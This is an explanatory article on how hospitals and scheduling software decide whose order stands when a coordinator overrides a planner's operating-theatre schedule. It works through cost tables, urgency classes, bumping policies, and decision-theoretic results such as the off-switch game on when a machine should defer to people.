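# Precedence rules between human instructions and automated planners in time-critical scheduling

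## What a supervisor and a scheduling program can disagree about

A precedence rule determines in advance whose decision stands when a scheduling program and the person in charge put urgent work in different orders. The program, or planner, uses optimisation, fixed rules or a learned model to compute where and when each job is done. The person in charge, or supervisor, is responsible for a shift's work and is allowed to change its priorities. In a hospital, the supervisor is typically a theatre coordinator or a charge nurse, and the work is a list of patients who need an operation that day.

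Suppose one of those patients gets worse in the early afternoon. The coordinator has just come from the bedside and moves the patient to the front of the list. The planner is working correctly, but it puts the same patient last because it still has the morning's observations and nobody has entered the new ones yet. People who work from lists can also miss a change like this. In *Attending to the micro in resource prioritisation*, a study of hospital staff working with long waiting lists for elective surgery, the staff who managed the list did not always know that a patient had deteriorated, because their system did not allow for active monitoring. An elective list moves slowly enough for someone to notice, but a list of urgent cases may not.

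### Three patients and one theatre

A schedule gives each case a theatre and a start time. *Decision support system for the operating room rescheduling problem* (van Essen, Hurink and colleagues, 2012) describes a program, designed for the Isala Clinics, a Dutch hospital, that rearranges the day's operations when the morning's schedule no longer works. Some of its conditions are hard constraints, which every acceptable schedule must meet: a theatre takes one operation at a time, the surgeon must be available, and some patients have a start deadline, the latest their case can start without expected harm. Among the schedules that meet these constraints, the program looks for the one with the lowest objective, a weighted sum of penalties for shifted start times, overtime, crowded recovery beds and so on. The weights determine how much each penalty counts.

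When an operation overruns or an emergency arrives, the program replans, meaning it recomputes the rest of the day's schedule without moving operations that have already started. The theatre manager then sees the three best schedules and may not want any of them. An instruction is a supervisor's statement of what the schedule must do, such as "this patient next". An override is an instruction that replaces something the program has already decided.

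A much smaller case is enough to put numbers on the conflict. One theatre is free and three patients are waiting for it. Patient A needs 30 minutes and has weight 2, B needs 60 minutes and has weight 3, and C needs 120 minutes and has weight 4. The cost of an order is each patient's weight times the minutes that the patient waits before the start, summed over all three. If the order is A, B, C, then A waits 0 minutes, B waits 30 and C waits 90, so the cost is 2 × 0 + 3 × 30 + 4 × 90 = 450. There are only six possible orders:

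| Order | A waits (min) | B waits (min) | C waits (min) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 30 | 90 | 450 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 90 | 480 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 150 | 30 | 570 |
| B, C, A | 180 | 0 | 60 | 600 |
| C, A, B | 120 | 150 | 0 | 690 |
| C, B, A | 180 | 120 | 0 | 720 |

The planner schedules the patients in the order A, B, C. Patient C goes last despite having the highest weight, because putting C's operation first would keep the other two waiting for two hours. With one theatre and no deadlines, scheduling patients from the highest ratio of weight to duration to the lowest always minimizes total weighted waiting time, and C's ratio (4/120) is half of A's (2/30).

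Now the coordinator says "C first". The planner's best schedule is then C, A, B, with a cost of 690. By the planner's figures, the instruction has raised the cost by 240, or about 53%.

That figure is less damning than it looks, because it relies on a weight of 4 for patient C, and the coordinator disputes that weight. If C's weight is 9, the order A, B, C costs 900, while C, A, B still costs 690, the lowest of the six, because C doesn't wait and its weight has no effect. C, A, B becomes the lowest-cost order once C's weight exceeds 8, so a coordinator who accepts the rest of the arithmetic and says "C first" is in effect claiming that C's weight is above 8. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the general point in their review, *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, that a solver's guarantee covers only the formulation it was given and the choices it controls.

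### Four sources of conflict

The words "C first" can come out of quite different situations, and the right response depends on which one it is.

In the opening case, the supervisor knows something that is missing from the planner's record, which is the usual argument for leaving people in charge. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (2025), for instance, presents a scheduling model for financial service teams. Its designers expect managers to use the recommendations as a starting point and mark some tasks as more critical than the system does, based on knowledge that is hard to model. They did not measure whether the managers' changes help. A lot of relevant knowledge has no field in the planner's record, but if the missing knowledge can be expressed as a number, the conflict can disappear without either side overruling the other. Someone enters the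 new observations, C's weight rises to 9, and the planner also puts C first.

A supervisor and a planner may also have the same facts but different aims. *A Recommendation System-Based Framework for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration in Industrial Timetabling Rescheduling* (2026) starts its case for keeping an expert involved in maintenance scheduling by noting that a mathematically optimal schedule may not match what the expert needs or prefers. Choosing the weights in the planner's objective more carefully can only partly solve this problem. Van Essen's team asked patients, wards and departments what they disliked, then scaled the weights so that each group contributed about equally to the objective. When they varied those weights, they found that the interests of patients, wards and theatre assistants conflicted with those of the recovery, radiology, pathology and logistics departments.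 Any set of weights therefore favours some groups over others, and fresh data will not change that.

Sometimes the supervisor is mistaken. The coordinator may have mixed up two patients or read too much into one bad blood pressure reading. If C's true weight is 4 after all, the error makes A wait 120 minutes instead of 0 and B wait 150 minutes instead of 30.

Mistakes are hard to tell from preferences because a preference can be recorded as a clinical fact. Mos, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *They Are Not Going to Be Happy*, studied how an academic hospital in the Netherlands ranks patients for elective surgery. One physician described assigning a higher urgency score to a patient they wanted to help. Another had given a high urgency to a patient who "keeps calling everyone all the time". A program that receives such a score cannot distinguish it from one that reflects a growing tumour.

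Finally, the planner's data or model may be wrong, and the supervisor may not notice. Estimated durations are an obvious weak point. In the Isala data, the average operation was expected to take 103 minutes but took 91, and single cases can be off by much more. These errors matter because durations affect the order as much as weights do. If C's operation takes 50 minutes instead of 120, putting C first is the best order under the same weights.

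Could the size of a disagreement show who is wrong? Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, gives a formula that suggests otherwise. Wen writes about industrial process control, where a human operator and an automated controller observe the same quantity, say a pressure. Each observation equals the true value plus whatever has gone wrong on that side, so the difference between them is

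(sensor fault + cyberattack) − (human error + sabotage).

A large difference shows that at least one side is wrong, but not which one. Equal errors cancel, so a coordinator and a planner that rely on the same wrong chart will agree. Wen's formula assumes there is one true value, so it applies to disputes about a patient's condition but not to disputes about aims.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) matches the response to the kind of disagreement: inquiry for uncertainty about a fact, deliberation for competing proposals, and possibly negotiation for conflicting interests. For patient C, inquiry would mean taking a new set of observations, while a dispute about how to weigh overtime against waiting would go to whoever sets the department's priorities. This is sensible, but someone must first work out what kind of disagreement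 it is, and the planner receives the same instruction, "C first", in every case. A precedence rule must therefore either work without that information or require the supervisor to supply it. Identifying the kind of disagreement and responding to it both take time.

### What makes the schedule time-critical

While people discuss the order, the theatre stands idle and all three patients wait, so each minute adds 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 to the schedule's cost. The planner's order and the coordinator's order differ in cost by 240, so after about 27 minutes of discussion, the delay has added as much as carrying out the wrong instruction would have.

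The other difficulty is that a started case can rarely be undone. Once patient A is under anaesthetic, the coordinator can start C at minute 30 at the earliest. Once C is on the table, A and B must wait two hours, even if the coordinator learns that the instruction was mistaken. If C's weight should have been 9 and the theatre starts A anyway, the order A, C, B gives a total weighted delay of 720, only 30 more than the best order. Starting C on a mistaken instruction adds 240. On these figures, it is safer to start a short case when in doubt, unless C cannot safely wait half an hour. The figures also assume that the harm of waiting grows evenly by the minute, which is least realistic for a deteriorating patient.

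Liu and colleagues account for both difficulties in a proposition about who should have the right to specify, release or change a schedule. They expect a benefit when these rights go to people who have the relevant information and are accountable for the result. They expect less benefit when coordination takes longer than the decision allows, or when nobody can reverse an intervention without a serious loss. They derive the proposition from theory and offer it for testing. The rights are divided differently across the field cases they review, and none of these cases includes a measurement of how the division affects performance.

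### Five candidate rules

The simplest rule is that the instruction always wins. C goes in at once and the planner rearranges A and B around it. *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) describes a framework built on this principle, in which human experts can reject a task, hand it to a software agent, move it elsewhere or take it over at any time. When an expert rejects a task, the optimiser sets that expert's capacity for it to zero and recomputes. The rule is fast and brings in everything the supervisor knows, but it also brings in the supervisor's mistakes, so its results depend on how often the supervisor is right.

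Alternatively, the plan stands until a named person approves a change. This arrangement is familiar for changes that the planner proposes. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists a level of automation at which the system acts only with the user's approval. (The newer edition is the FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016).) For changes that the supervisor proposes, the rule has force only if someone else must approve them, or if the supervisor must at least see "690 against 450" and confirm. Wen considers sending conflicts to a human third party for a prompt ruling. But as Mirsky and colleagues note, repeated requests for approval burden people, and passing a decision upwards achieves little if the person at the top lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. A's operation also begins while the decision is pending.

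Authority can also be split by subject, with people setting urgency and the planner setting times. The coordinator may then raise C's weight but may not order that C go first. Raising the weight from 4 to 7 produces the order A, C, B, which neither side had proposed, and only a weight above 8 puts C first. The hospital that Mos and colleagues studied uses a version of this split with humans in both roles. Physicians give each patient a score from A to K, and scheduling staff, typically without medical training, fit the patients into the available time. Physicians still influence the times, since they raise scores to get patients in sooner and can overrule the schedule outright. The evidence is thin (six physicians interviewed, eight schedulers observed over 18 hours, all elective surgery), but whoever controls the weights has an incentive to exaggerate, because a high enough weight moves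 any patient to the front.

A split by time gives the supervisor a fixed period to answer, after which the planner acts. The FAA's list also includes this level, with "a limited time to veto" before the system executes. The same chapter advises that automation should not leave users without a means of override "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision". Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, explain that asking and waiting is dangerous because the person may never reply, leaving everyone who depends on the decision stuck. They propose preparing a sequence in advance, in which the program might ask a person, then postpone the activity to buy time, then decide for itself. They used this approach for more than six months in an office system that rescheduled meetings, among other chores. A meeting can be postponed by a quarter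 of an hour with only some annoyance, but patient C cannot. In an operating theatre, it is better to ask before the previous operation ends, because waiting five minutes for an answer then costs nothing, whereas the same wait with the theatre empty costs 45.

The remaining candidate is a rule that both the planner and the supervisor must respect clinical limits, which in hospitals usually come from urgency classes that clinicians assign. If C must start within 60 minutes, the planner may not choose A, B, C, because C would start at minute 90. If A must start within 90 minutes, the coordinator may not insist on C, A, B, because A would start at minute 120. Only A, C, B meets both deadlines, at a cost of 570. The Isala program already treats medical deadlines as hard constraints on its own schedules, and this rule would apply them to the supervisor's decisions too. The limits will often allow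 several orders, so this rule must be combined with one of the others to decide who chooses among them. A deadline set from the morning's observations can also be as out of date by the afternoon as C's weight was, and it would then constrain the person who has seen the patient.

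## How hospitals decide which urgent case goes first

Hospitals ranked urgent operations long before software could, and they still rely on written policies, phone calls and the judgement of whoever runs the theatres that day. Many sort patients into urgency classes, each with a maximum wait that sets a deadline for starting the operation.

### A maximum wait for each class

*Development of a Decision Support System for Operating Room Schedule Management* (Smid, 2024), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes the four urgency classes used at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. An S1 patient must have surgery within one hour, an S2 patient within eight hours and an S3 patient within 24 hours. An S4 patient can wait between 24 and 72 hours. The surgeon chooses the class and reports it to the theatre coordinator. National guidance lists operations by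 class, but hospitals may change these lists. Leiden's list puts some operations in a more urgent class than the national one does.

An S1 case goes into the first theatre that becomes free, whichever specialty is using it. Classes with longer time limits allow much more choice about the order. Suppose patients A, B and C are all S2 and their operations take three and a half hours in total. All six possible orders start every operation well within the eight-hour limit, so the class can't be used to choose among them.

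The limits are also less strict in practice. Smid interviewed four members of staff at Leiden, two of them anaesthesiologists who coordinate the theatres. One coordinator thought that once the limit is 24 hours or more, it matters little whether the patient waits 24 hours or 48. An S3 patient who doesn't fit into today's schedule goes on tomorrow's emergency list, and S4 patients sometimes slip by several days. Even the one-hour limit can be missed. The same coordinator described calls from surgeons asking why an S1 patient registered at 10:00 was still waiting at 12:30 while a theatre stood empty. A planner that treated these limits as hard constraints would find no acceptable schedule on days when staff manage by exceeding them.

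Rocha, da Costa and Utiyama (2024), in *Resource management strategies for prioritizing non-scheduled surgical procedures*, describe a large public hospital in São Paulo that performs about 280 unscheduled operations a month. Individual physicians used to set priorities there, which the hospital blamed for inconsistency and discord between teams. As a first step towards a central rule, the hospital asked 17 general and trauma surgeons to rate the priority of 50 real cases. Their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.959, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because all 17 surgeons worked in the same field, and cases that range from the most urgent to the least are easier to agree on than three patients who are about equally ill.

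The specialties then agreed on time limits and sorted their own procedures into them. A surgical team now fills in a form when it requests a theatre, a shared screen shows everyone the resulting list, and a daily meeting of surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and managers settles the order. In the first month, the meeting followed the suggested priority for 81% of 134 procedures. It departed from the suggestion in the other 25 or so, but Rocha and colleagues give neither the reasons nor what happened to those patients. They do give the waiting times for 2023:

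| Time limit | Operations | Median wait (hours) | Middle half of waits (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 340 | 1.26 | 0.54–2.43 |
| 1 to 6 hours | 597 | 4.90 | 2.12–9.38 |
| 6 to 24 hours | 736 | 16.62 | 7.42–30.53 |
| 24 to 48 hours | 764 | 47.49 | 19.5–111.58 |
| More than 48 hours | 71 | 29.30 | 10.13–152.51 |

Rocha and colleagues state that over 80% of these 2,508 operations took place within the recommended time, but the medians and quartiles in the table show that at most about 72% did. At least half of the patients with a one-hour limit waited longer than an hour, and at least a quarter of the patients in each of the next three classes waited past their limit. There are no waiting times from before the change, so it is impossible to tell whether the central rule helped.

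*Impact of changed management policies on operating room efficiency* (Sandbaek, Helgheim and colleagues, 2014) compared 23,515 operations from before and after a Norwegian referral hospital introduced a new urgency classification. Afterwards, the hospital fitted in 7.1% more operating time without more work outside normal hours. But it had also changed its booking system and its allocation of theatres, so the classification may have contributed little to the increase. A hospital can also increase its total operating time while taking urgent patients in the wrong order.

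### Whose operation gives way

An urgency class determines how soon a patient must start, but somebody else may already have the theatre. Hospitals handle this with a bumping policy, which lays down whose operation gives way. The University of Toledo Medical Center's *Pre-empting of Electively Scheduled Cases and Trauma Alerts* (2026) dates from 1994, and the hospital reaffirmed it in January 2026. When an emergency operation from the night runs into the morning's elective schedule, staff work through these steps:

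1. If any of the twelve main theatres is open, staff rearrange the first cases of the day so that they still start on time. Cases that need less space or equipment get the smaller rooms.
2. If the surgeon doing the emergency also has a first case that morning, that case waits until the emergency is over. A surgeon who can run two rooms at once may start it earlier if another room becomes available.
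3. If no theatre is free and the surgeon has no elective case, the emergency takes a room that was due to start later than the normal time.
4. If there is no such room, it takes one from the same specialty, so an orthopaedic emergency displaces orthopaedic patients.
5. Failing that, the operating room supervisor or a designee reviews the schedule and picks a room. Cases may be exempt at this point because they are themselves "semi-emergent".

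During the day, a true emergency may get an extra theatre if the anaesthesiology coordinator and the nursing house supervisor judge that enough staff and equipment are immediately available. Otherwise, the surgeon who needs the theatre must displace their own patients first, then other patients in the same specialty. They must also speak directly to the surgeon who loses the slot. Displaced patients get priority access afterwards.

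Most of these steps depend on start times and specialties rather than on how ill the displaced patients are, so a program could apply them without any clinical data. Suppose C becomes a true emergency, and C's surgeon is also due to operate on B, while a colleague is due to operate on A. B is displaced, even if A could wait more safely. This gives the hospital a quick, predictable decision. Making surgeons displace their own patients first probably also discourages them from exaggerating urgency, because it would disrupt their own lists, though this doesn't apply to a surgeon with no list that day.

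The policy has no rule for a surgeon who refuses to be bumped, or for a coordinator and a nursing supervisor who disagree about the available staff. The hospital has reviewed the policy 14 times since 1994, which suggests that someone there takes it seriously. But the policy is evidence only of what the hospital wants its staff to do, and there is no count of how often they follow the steps.

### Ordered priorities for the day of surgery

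Toledo's rule covers emergencies. Much of a coordinator's day goes on smaller conflicts, such as which of two theatres gets the only free nurse. Franklin Dexter, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Iowa, has worked on these for decades. In a review of the research, Dexter, Epstein and colleagues (2004), in *Making management decisions on the day of surgery*, proposed settling them with ordered priorities, in which a lower priority counts only between options that are equal on all the higher ones:

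1. **Safety.** Urgent patients start by their medical deadlines, with suitable staff and a suitable room.
2. **Access.** Every scheduled operation goes ahead unless it would be unsafe.
3. **Overrun.** Theatres run as little as possible beyond their staffed hours.
4. **Waiting.** Patients wait as little as possible past their scheduled start or, in urgent cases, from the time they are ready.

Later versions of the list put personal preferences and professional satisfaction at the very bottom.

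AORN's *Drawing up winning schedule* (2005), in which Dexter applies the list to seven small disputes, explains this order. If avoiding overrun ranked above access, a hospital would refuse any operation it expected to finish late. If avoiding waits ranked above avoiding overrun, staff would leave gaps of several hours between surgeons to prevent late starts, and every theatre would run into the evening.

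One of the disputes begins when an admissions nurse calls in sick. At 11 a.m., two theatres are ready for their next patients, and the remaining staff must choose which patient to prepare first. Theatre 1 is ahead of schedule, but its cases will probably last until 4 p.m., an hour after the staffed day ends. Theatre 2 is an hour behind and will finish at 2 p.m., so its surgeon has more reason to complain. Neither choice endangers anyone or cancels an operation, so safety and access don't determine the order. Theatre 1 gets its patient first because a delay there would add to the overrun, while a delay in theatre 2 would only make people wait.

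In another dispute, two theatres need supplies, but only one nurse is available to fetch them. Theatre 1 calls first, and then theatre 2 calls urgently because an instrument has broken and the surgeon is scrubbed and frustrated. Neither theatre will overrun. Regardless of the surgeon's frustration, the nurse goes to theatre 2 because it is running late with three more patients to follow, while theatre 1 is running early with only one more.

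The list also changes what the coordinator has to show in order to put patient C first. With a single theatre, A, B and C take 210 minutes in any order, so the overrun is always the same, and all three get their operations. Only safety and waiting remain. Counting each patient's minutes equally, A, B, C means 120 minutes of waiting in total, and C, A, B means 270. The coordinator can therefore justify "C first" only on grounds of safety, and only if C must start in less than 30 minutes. If C can wait half an hour, A can go first and C second, for a total of 180. The argument is then about a single clinical claim, which another clinician can check at the bedside, instead of about whether C's weight should be above 8. (Putting ordered priorities into a planner's mathematics is a separate problem.)

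This is only as reliable as the deadlines, and the list contains no method for setting them. If a coordinator in Leiden treats 24 hours as 48, the top priority depends partly on that coordinator's opinion. AORN's seven disputes also involve elective cases booked well in advance. When every case in the queue is urgent, Dexter accepts first scheduled, first served, which would put C first because it was booked first.

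### How closely managers follow the order

*Event-based knowledge elicitation of operating room management decision-making* describes a method that consultants had used at 22 hospitals to compare each hospital's habits with these priorities. The consultants start from 45 short written scenarios, each with a recommended decision. A program fills in local details, such as room names, specialties and working hours, from the hospital's records. Managers use these details to interpret the scenarios, since "OR 1" might mean the room with the eye microscope at one hospital and the trauma room at another. In a one-hour web conference, managers delete every scenario that matches their routine practice. The remaining scenarios show where they depart from the recommendations.

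In 2009, managers at three private hospitals in the United States went through 41 to 43 scenarios and kept only three to five. That may not mean they decide well, because every scenario came with its recommended answer and managers only had to agree. In earlier simulations cited in the same article, anaesthesiologists and nurses who had to decide for themselves whether to move cases did worse than random guessing. At the three hospitals, poor allocation and scheduling of theatre time had also raised the labour costs of anaesthesia by 20% to 30%. A few bad habits may account for that increase, or the managers may have been describing what they meant to do rather than what they did.

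All three hospitals departed from the recommendation in the same scenario, which appears in full in *Event-based knowledge elicitation of operating room management decision-making*. At noon, two theatres will be ready for their next patients in 45 minutes, and the staffed day ends at 5 p.m. OR 1 is half an hour ahead of schedule, with cases booked until 7 p.m. OR 13 is half an hour behind, with cases booked until 5 p.m. The recommendation is to prepare OR 1's patient first, because OR 1 will overrun. A manager could reasonably object that OR 13 will also overrun, finishing at 5:30 if it stays half an hour behind, so a minute's delay would add a minute of overrun in either room. The choice would then depend on waiting, which favours OR 13, so even a strict order of priorities can give opposite answers depending on how someone reads the forecast.

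### What never reaches the computer

Incomplete records can make a good decision look like a bad one. The same article describes an operation that ran past staffed hours in OR 3. According to the hospital's data, it could have started earlier in OR 4, but the surgeon's assistant was busy in OR 5, and the hospital's system didn't record where assistants were. A planner using that data would have recommended the move to OR 4, and anyone auditing the manager's decision later would have agreed with that recommendation.

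At Leiden, a coordinator walks around the theatres with a printed schedule and writes news from phone calls on the back. Smid first drew up a flowchart of the coordinators' work from the hospital's written policy and published research, which had them changing the schedule when total overrun reached one hour. The coordinators instead try to have at most six theatres running after 4 p.m., since there are normally six teams to staff them. One coordinator no longer keeps track of this limit, because it can be anything from four to seven depending on who is off sick. The data that does reach the computer can also be wrong. Someone may enter 0 or 1 as the expected duration of an emergency operation, and the surgeon named in the record is not always the one who operates.

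Schedules also go out of date quickly. *Resilience in the Surgical Scheduling to Support Adaptive Scheduling System* (Wiyartanti, Lim and colleagues, 2020) compared the schedules printed the afternoon before surgery with what took place at a university hospital in Seoul. Over 20 days, the number of operations rose from the 1,016 planned to 1,391. An examination on the morning of surgery could change the schedule, but the hospital's ordering system could not pass such updates on to the surgical team.

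Hospital staff decide the order partly by factors that would be awkward to enter into any system. In the four surgical departments that Mos and colleagues studied, physicians first gave each patient an urgency score, though one said the codes "almost never really fit" and usually chose six weeks. Scheduling staff then sorted the waiting list by score and application date, but they might skip the patients at the top to find someone whose operation fitted a free hour. If an emergency forced them to postpone someone, they considered how often each patient had already been cancelled, and one scheduler put that ahead of urgency. Another preferred to postpone one long operation because it disappointed one patient instead of four. A third tried harder to find a new date for patients who cried on the phone.

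The researchers concluded that staff later justified some of these choices with formal or clinical reasons. One scheduler told a patient that pain would not speed things up, found an opening anyway, and then recorded in the file that the patient had called in a lot of pain. The note was accurate, but a program that learned from such files would learn only the official reason for a choice.

These are small studies of places with known problems. Mos and colleagues chose three of their four departments because patients there waited longer than planned, even after allowing for their scores, and the fourth because it worked closely with those three. Staff in these departments may therefore improvise more than most. People who schedule elective surgery also have days to think. Wiyartanti and colleagues observed the theatres in Seoul for a single day, just before a national election and medical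 conferences, when no operation could move to a later date. The studies show several ways that missing information changes the order of urgent cases, but they cannot show how often this happens.

### Which human decides

Hospitals give parts of the decision to different people, so a rule that "the human decides" is incomplete. In Seoul, a fourth-year resident runs the schedule, supervised by senior anaesthesiologists. In Toledo, the decision may fall to the surgeon with the emergency, the operating room supervisor, or two coordinators who have to agree. In São Paulo, staff settle the day's order in a meeting.

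Surgeons can influence the order of urgent cases even when a coordinator formally decides it. Leiden's policy lets the coordinator decide in consultation with the surgical specialties, but the surgeon assigns the urgency class and can change the plan if the available slot doesn't suit. One coordinator described telling a surgeon that no theatre would be free until 11 p.m. The surgeon might then reply that the case isn't urgent enough to operate on at night, let the patient eat, and put the patient on the next day's emergency list. The urgency of a case therefore depends partly on which slot is available. An automated planner that was given the original class but not the surgeon's later decision would keep trying to schedule the patient for that night.

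Clinicians also disagree with each other about how urgent a case is, often without saying so. In the hospital that Mos and colleagues studied, no national or hospital guideline defined the urgency scores, and physicians assigned them without consulting their department. Physicians noticed that some colleagues consistently gave their own patients higher scores, but professional autonomy and hierarchy discouraged them from objecting. They were more willing to overrule scheduling staff, one of whom said, "I am not medically trained, so I trust what the physician tells me".

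Patient C's surgeon could say "C first" while A's surgeon says "A first" and the coordinator has yet to decide. If human instructions always overrode the planner, it would have two contradictory orders. The precedence rule has to name the person whose instruction counts, and who takes over when that person is operating or is one of the surgeons competing for the slot.

Smid showed Leiden's staff a mock-up of a decision support system that displayed the day's progress and suggested alternative schedules. They liked having the information in one place and asked for suggestions that took staff and equipment into account. One coordinator wanted advice on which emergency to take first, partly to have something to show the surgeon. The team leader of the anaesthesia staff expected to tell surgeons that "it's the data that's speaking". Used this way, the planner would strengthen the coordinator's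 position in disputes with surgeons, even though it had no formal authority over either. This would be true even if its suggestion relied on a duration of 0 or 1 that somebody had entered just to fill in the field.

Smid recommends that only the coordinator be able to change the schedule in the system, while others can view it. Responsibility for rescheduling decisions would stay where it is now. The planner would receive instructions only from the coordinator, although surgeons would still influence those instructions by phone. The recommendation is based on interviews with four people at one hospital, none of them surgeons. They were responding to a mock-up whose output had never conflicted with anyone's decision.

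## When following an instruction beats keeping the plan

Even when a hospital has named one coordinator whose instructions count, the coordinator and the planner can disagree. Suppose the coordinator says "C first" while the planner's best order is still A, B, C. One way to choose is to treat the instruction as evidence, though not proof, that C has got worse, and use decision theory to work out when following it has the lower expected loss. The arguments are purely formal. They show which numbers matter, but someone still has to find their values in a real hospital.

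### Two thresholds

Let C's true weight be 10 with probability p, and otherwise 4, as recorded. Three orders are worth considering, because each of the other three always costs more than one of these:

| Order | Cost if C's weight is 4 | Cost if C's weight is 10 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (the plan) | 450 | 990 | 450 + 540p |
| A, C, B (a compromise) | 570 | 750 | 570 + 180p |
| C, A, B (the instruction) | 690 | 690 | 690 |

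The plan has the lowest loss when p is below 1/3, the instruction when p is above 2/3, and the compromise in between.

If the software offers only the plan and the instruction, following the instruction is better once p exceeds 4/9. This threshold is below one half because keeping the plan when C has got worse costs an extra 300, while moving C needlessly costs an extra 240. It can therefore make sense to follow a coordinator who is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

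p depends on how the coordinator behaves. Suppose that one in ten patients like C has deteriorated since the morning, and that the coordinator says "C first" for 90% of those who have deteriorated and 10% of those who haven't. Out of 100 such patients, nine prompt a correct instruction and nine prompt a false alarm, so p is 0.5 and the compromise is best. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, p rises to 2/3, and following the instruction is as good as the compromise. If the rate is 20%, p falls to 1/3, and keeping the plan is as good as the compromise. A hospital would need good records of past overrides to tell these rates apart.

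### What a question is worth

Instead of guessing, someone could check. At p = 0.5, the best choice without further information is the compromise, with an expected cost of 660. With a certain answer, the cost would be 450 half the time and 690 the other half, or 570 on average, so the answer saves 90. But with C's expected weight at 7, each minute that the theatre stands empty costs 12, so asking pays only if the answer comes within 7.5 minutes. The limit changes with p:

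| p | Saving from a certain answer | Cost of an idle minute | Longest wait worth accepting (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 9.6 | 3.1 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 11 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 2/3 | 80 | 13 | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 14.4 | 1.7 |

If the coordinator's answer is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, it saves 63 instead of 90 at p = 0.5, and the longest acceptable wait drops to just over five minutes. If it is wrong a third of the time, it saves nothing.

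A branch of scheduling theory studies this trade-off. In *An Adversarial Model for Scheduling with Testing* (2017), each job has a known maximum duration, and a test that takes one unit of time reveals the job's actual duration. The test runs on the same machine as the jobs, so it may delay many of them. *Scheduling with Testing* (2026) gives the example of mass-casualty events, in which the same few medical staff both examine and treat patients. Earlier work by Levi and colleagues, summarised in *Scheduling with Obligatory Tests* (2024), is closest to patient C's case because its tests also reveal a job's weight.

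An operating theatre has an advantage over these models because checking on C usually doesn't need the theatre, so the team can start A's operation while someone goes to C's bedside. If the answer arrives within 30 minutes, the team operates next on C if C is worse, and on B otherwise. The cost is then 750 or 450, which averages 600 at p = 0.5. Keeping the theatre empty until the answer comes is better only if it comes within two and a half minutes.

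Questions also take up the coordinator's attention. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns separate penalties to the machine's question and the human's review. If the human simply trusts the proposal, the question still incurs its penalty but doesn't change the outcome. A planner that asked about every case would interrupt the coordinator all day, mostly about cases that nobody disputes.

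### Why a start deadline comes first

If C must start within 20 minutes, only the orders that start with C are left. Of these two, C, A, B is better whatever the value of p.

Averaging can miss this. At p = 0.1, the plan has an expected cost of 504, compared with 690 for putting C first. The plan's expected cost would still be lower even if C were likely to die while waiting, unless somebody had assigned a penalty to that death. If the penalty for missing the deadline is 10,000, C should go first once the chance that the deadline is real exceeds about 1.9%. If the penalty is 1,000, the threshold is about 19%. The order would depend on an invented number, which is a good reason to make the deadline a hard constraint instead.

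*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly ranks safety goals above a machine's ordinary task when people need to be able to correct the machine or switch it off.

This works when clinicians have already set the deadline. If every suspected deadline became a hard constraint, one anxious caller could displace everyone else, so a clinician has to decide when a suspicion is strong enough to record as a deadline.

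### Why an uncertain machine gains by letting a person decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. A robot can take some action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. If π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, the robot's gain from waiting is

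Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A rational person approves the action exactly when U is at least 0. The robot can't lose by waiting, because the person blocks bad actions and allows good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative in this case, and that it is positive whenever the robot's distribution gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

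In the theatre, the action is running the plan, and "off" means putting C first. Compared with putting C first, the plan saves 240 if C's weight is 4 and loses 300 if it is 10. If the probability p that the weight is 10 is 0.1, running the plan without asking gains 0.9 × 240 − 0.1 × 300 = 186 on average. Leaving the choice to a coordinator who knows C's weight gains 0.9 × 240 = 216, so deferring is better even though the plan is right nine times out of ten.

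The proof relies on strong assumptions: the robot has no goal except the person's good, the person knows U and never errs, there is only one decision, and asking takes no time or effort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax the assumption that the person never errs, using the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They also find that a machine with too much uncertainty defers readily but achieves little, and that this loss grows with the number of available actions. The loss could be serious for a planner, since ten patients can go through one theatre in more than 3.6 million orders.

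How reliable must the supervisor be? Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the question to five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average gain if it is good, its average loss if it is bad, and the chance that the human judges correctly in each case. At p = 0.1, deferring to the coordinator gains

216 × (1 − r) − 30 × m,

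where r is the share of good plans that the coordinator wrongly rejects and m is the share of bad plans that the coordinator wrongly lets through. Wrong rejections do about seven times as much damage, because most plans are good. Once r exceeds about 14%, deferring is worse than running the plan, even if the coordinator catches every bad one. So the better the planner is, the fewer false alarms a supervisor can afford.

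Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, makes the same objection using the example of an assistant that is 90% confident its user wants a particular hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so an error rate of about 1.2% in the user's answers makes asking the worse choice. Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Under some standard assumptions, a machine that can still choose its action after hearing the answer can't expect to lose by listening, but a machine that must comply can. Whether a machine defers then depends on its prior probabilities, which are about as hard to specify as its goals. This is a serious objection because the off-switch argument was supposed to show that a machine could be safe without a perfect specification.

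### When each side knows something

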